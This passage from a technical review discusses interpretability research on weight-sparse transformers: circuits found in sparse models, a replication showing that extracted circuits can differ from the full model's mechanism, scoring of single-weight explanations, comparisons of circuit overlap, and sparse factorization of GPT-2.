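The sparsest model is not the easiest to understand by every measure. A node is easier to explain if it only signals whether something is present and its exact activation doesn't matter. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced each node in a circuit with a version that can take only two values and measured how well the circuit still worked. The results were noisy, but wider models with the same L0 tended to do better. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights did better, possibly because a model with very few connections has to pack more information into the strength of each signal.

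### The circuit that closes a string

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs its task almost perfectly. It needs one MLP layer and one attention head. An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at every token it can look at. The weight it gives to token t is

```
exp(q · k_t) / Σ_s exp(q · k_s)
```

and its output is the average of the values under these weights. The circuit works as follows:

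```
opening token     neuron A   positive for (" and for ('               → key
                  neuron B   positive for (" and negative for ('      → value
last token        query      always positive
head output       positive   → close with ")
                  negative   → close with ')
```

Neuron A marks where the string began, and neuron B records which quote began it. Because the query is positive, the head attends to the token with the large key and copies that token's value to the end of the string, which selects the matching quote.

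A made-up example shows why this is reliable. The query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere. The opening quote then gets 94% of the attention, and the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94. With 255 other tokens, the opening quote gets only 37% of the attention, but the sign of the output is still correct.

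Gao and colleagues tested one simplification in this account, that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value for all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The query therefore varies a little, but most of its effect comes from the constant part.

The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Since 41 edges are few enough to inspect one by one, Gao and colleagues think a person might have found this circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. Some of the circuit's nodes keep their meaning outside the task. In ordinary training text, one channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this channel because it was an especially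 clear case.

### Predicting the full model's mistakes

A second circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. One attention head gives nearly equal weight to all tokens, so it outputs the average of a signal that marks open brackets. A second head signals a nested list if this average is above a threshold.

An average is an unreliable way to count open brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the complete, unpruned model did so. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists.

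These predictions are better evidence than a low task loss because they concern the whole model on inputs that the search never used. However, the circuit drawing is less complete than the one for quotes. Gao and colleagues removed parts that they judged redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

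In the third circuit, one attention head copies a variable's name to the place where the code creates the variable, and a later head uses the name to retrieve the variable's type. The circuit's seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the second or third circuit without examples of the task. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits and chose them because they looked simple, so the three don't show how difficult a typical circuit is.

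### Circuits that differ from the model

The search for circuits has a weakness that the replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by Drori, exposes. Drori's two-layer models, trained on the SimpleStories collection, differ in width as well as sparsity:

| Width | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
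| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Besides the exponential annealing schedule, his training differs from OpenAI's recipe in two ways. His models also keep only a quarter of the activations in the residual stream, and he trained them together with maps to and from a dense model. He came to regret training with the maps because he never used them in his results. When searching for circuits, he set the activations of switched-off nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post reports generally finding the opposite.

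Gao and colleagues' main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, mostly held up in Drori's tests. All three of his sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one when choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and when choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. When choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counts nodes, not edges, so the choice of unit can't explain why the sparse models' circuits were smaller.

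He then ran the search on a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found circuits of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

This is less surprising given how much freedom the search has. There are about 2^290 ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and the nonsense task requires only one distinction, which the model already makes for real pronouns. The search just has to find nodes that happen to pass this distinction on to the wrong words. It is mildly reassuring that the search needs three times as many nodes, but a small circuit with a low loss clearly doesn't prove that the model works that way.

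Other circuits perform a real task by a different method from the full model's. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head gives every token equal weight, whereas in the full model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit still succeeds because the search kept only values that are large at names and almost zero elsewhere. In another circuit, a node responds to female names, though it responds to male names in the full model.

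The most direct evidence comes from prompts like "when mia was at the park, leo urged", where the next word should be "her". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people have opposite genders. On these prompts, a model can answer correctly by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found a circuit that follows the second rule and gets almost all same-gender prompts wrong.

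Normalization may be one cause. Before each layer, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. Switching off most nodes reduces the total activation, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak nodes can then determine the output. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. These circuits generalized better in the model of width 3,072 but worse in the one of width 1,024, so this alone doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's models also normalize their activations, and their search can amplify weak outputs directly when it rescales the final scores.

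Another commenter suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running to maximize the task loss. A circuit that works only because certain ablations happen to cancel out should fail this test.

Drori limits his conclusion to the search algorithm and says that his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. But they weaken the evidence for it, because Gao and colleagues obtained their 16-fold difference with this kind of search. Gao's team used mean ablation, which Drori thinks may be more faithful, and tested necessity as well as sufficiency. They acknowledge, however, that their circuits don't meet stricter standards, such as the requirement that an irrelevant node may take any value it normally takes, not just its average. Drori proposes repeating the size comparison with a search that passes a good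 test of faithfulness. Until someone does this, the 16-fold figure is less well supported than the bracket circuit, which made correct predictions about the full model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

More recently, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine at which tokens removing a single nonzero weight from an MLP layer changes the model's predictions, without searching for circuits.

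The researchers set a weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and find the positions where the predictions change most. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, receives these positions with eight tokens of context on either side and writes 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight matters. To score a function f, the researchers measure four losses: L₀ for the original model, L∅ with the weight removed everywhere, L_f with the weight active only where f is true, and L_not f with the weight active only where f is false.

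```
recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)
inverse  = 1 − (L_not f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)
score    = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)
```

A good function has a recovery near 1, because the weight has its effect where the function is true, and an inverse near 0, because the weight has no effect elsewhere. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function checks whether the token is "import" or "from", with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A function that was true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5. To pass the test, a function must score at least 0.75 and be true at no more than half of the positions.

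With 100 attempts, some function may fit by luck, much as a search over nodes can find a circuit by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore rescore the best function on text that played no part in choosing it. One column of the table below uses a single held-out sample. For the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten further samples reaches 0.75 and is clearly above the level of an uninterpretable weight. All figures are percentages of the nonzero weights that they sampled:

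| Model | Same text | One held-out sample | Ten held-out samples (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 ± 1.7 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 ± 1.1 |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

Before the check on held-out samples, 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text, appear to have an explanation. Almost none of these explanations hold on the held-out samples, compared with close to half of those for the sparse models.

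The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for weights with a single short description. This range matches none of the columns, and the paper doesn't explain it. The closest figures in the text are for weights whose removal has a large effect on the loss. Up to 20 to 30% of these pass in the sparse models and 0 to 3% in the dense ones. If the abstract's range covers only these weights, the abstract omits an important restriction. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are safer to quote because they cover all sampled nonzero weights.

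The four models ranked in the same order when the threshold changed or a different language model wrote the functions. The absolute rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points from one language model to another, with stronger ones explaining more weights. The functions also use only nearby tokens. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, and one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. A weight that responds to something more distant or abstract would count as uninterpretable, so the rates probably understate how many weights have a simple role. A function that describes when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight then does.

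A neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim analysed the 20 with the strongest effects. Removing any one of the other 66 had no measurable effect on the loss, but top-k projection kept them because of their magnitude. These weights may be drifting near the top-k threshold because of noisy gradients, or they may matter only in combination or on rare inputs, which removing them one at a time wouldn't reveal.

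### Comparing circuits between models

Even with a sound search, whether two circuits look alike can depend on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some models were dense, and the others were trained with top-k to have 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights at zero. They compared the circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one after training both further with reinforcement learning.

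They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both. For the ten most important attention heads in each model, the overlap on solved problems was 0.67, equivalent to two lists sharing eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so the same ones filled both lists. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03.

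A comparison of groups of connections gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the random baseline of 0.155. High overlap can also be uninformative. Two extractions from the same sparse model overlapped by nearly 0.8, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always state the extraction rule, the loss threshold, the treatment of ties and the random baseline.

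The selected nodes still affected the model's accuracy. Circuits for proofs that combine two simple rules contain nodes that are absent from the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these nodes in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

Gao and colleagues hope that researchers can use sparse models to learn which mechanisms to look for in dense ones. The low overlap that Sheng and Fu found makes it unlikely that the same components do the same job in both kinds of model. The mechanism could still be the same at a more general level, as it seems to be in the one proof they give as an example, where information takes a similar route through different components.

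### Sparse connections for a dense model

Gao and colleagues have a preliminary method for linking sparse models to dense ones. They train a sparse model together with *bridges*, maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, changing a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The method still requires training a whole sparse model.

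Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's weights instead. They approximate each matrix by a product of two sparse ones:

```
W ≈ A · B
```

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Their algorithm finds A and B by alternating between them, repeatedly using hard thresholding to cut each to a fixed number of nonzero entries. This is also a top-k projection, but it is used to approximate existing weights.

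They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the blocks of GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights and was pretrained following Gao and colleagues. The factorized model had a higher loss, so they then trained the values of its nonzero entries without changing their positions.

| Model | Nonzero weights | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 26.77 million | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
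| Factorized, then fine-tuned | 26.77 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Pretrained as a sparse model | 26.77 million | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The token counts leave out the original training of GPT-2, which the factorized model builds on. The method therefore needs very little additional training data if someone already has a dense model to explain, but the table doesn't show that it needs less data overall.

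Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits on four tasks and counted the edges needed to keep a given share of the model's performance, or to cause a given drop when they ablated the circuit. The sparse-pretrained model and the fine-tuned factorized model were broadly comparable on two tasks, comparing numbers and matching pronouns to names. On the other two, one about function documentation and one about identifying a person in a sentence, ablating the sparse-pretrained model's circuits hardly reduced its performance and sometimes improved it. Ablating the fine-tuned factorized model's circuits caused the required drop on all four tasks.

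A failed ablation test can mean that the ranking of nodes missed the important ones, or that other parts of the model compensated for the ablated nodes. The sparse-pretrained model may also have been poor at these tasks before ablation, since it was trained on few tokens and models with equal average loss can differ in skill on a particular task.

### Projection compared with other routes to sparsity

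Nearly all the evidence on interpretability compares sparse models with dense ones. It supports the claim that models with few connections are easier to read, but it can't show whether projecting after every optimizer step helps beyond making the weights sparse. The comparisons also have gaps. For example, Drori's dense model is 128 channels wide and his sparse ones are at least 1,024, so they differ in width as well as sparsity.

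Gao and colleagues suggest that sparsity helps because connections are scarce, an explanation that applies regardless of how a model became sparse. When they compared projection with learned gates, they measured only the loss. Sheng and Fu varied the share of zeros but not the method of producing them.

Only Yan and colleagues compare circuits in models that have the same number of nonzero weights but acquired their zeros in different ways. In their experiment, the model without sparse pretraining did at least as well as the sparse-pretrained one. This is evidence against the idea that small circuits require sparse pretraining, but only at 68% zeros, far from the 99.9% of OpenAI's sparsest models. The two models also differed in other ways. The factorized model has two matrices in place of each original one, which gives it a different kind of unit, and the sparse-pretrained model lacked the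 activation sparsity used in OpenAI's recipe.

The route to a given L0 could matter for two reasons. First, a method that reaches a lower loss at the same L0 leaves room to reduce L0 further, which would shrink the circuits. Second, a network that can only lose connections may be unable to reorganize. If a concept occupies ten channels at the end of the dense phase, moving it into one channel may require connections that training has already removed.

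A direct test would compare OpenAI's recipe with an otherwise identical run in which no zeroed weight can return. If the two runs produced circuits of similar size at equal pretraining loss, and similar robust rates for individual weights, gradual pruning would be enough for interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test could also show whether weights that returned from zero are as easy to explain as those that were never zeroed.
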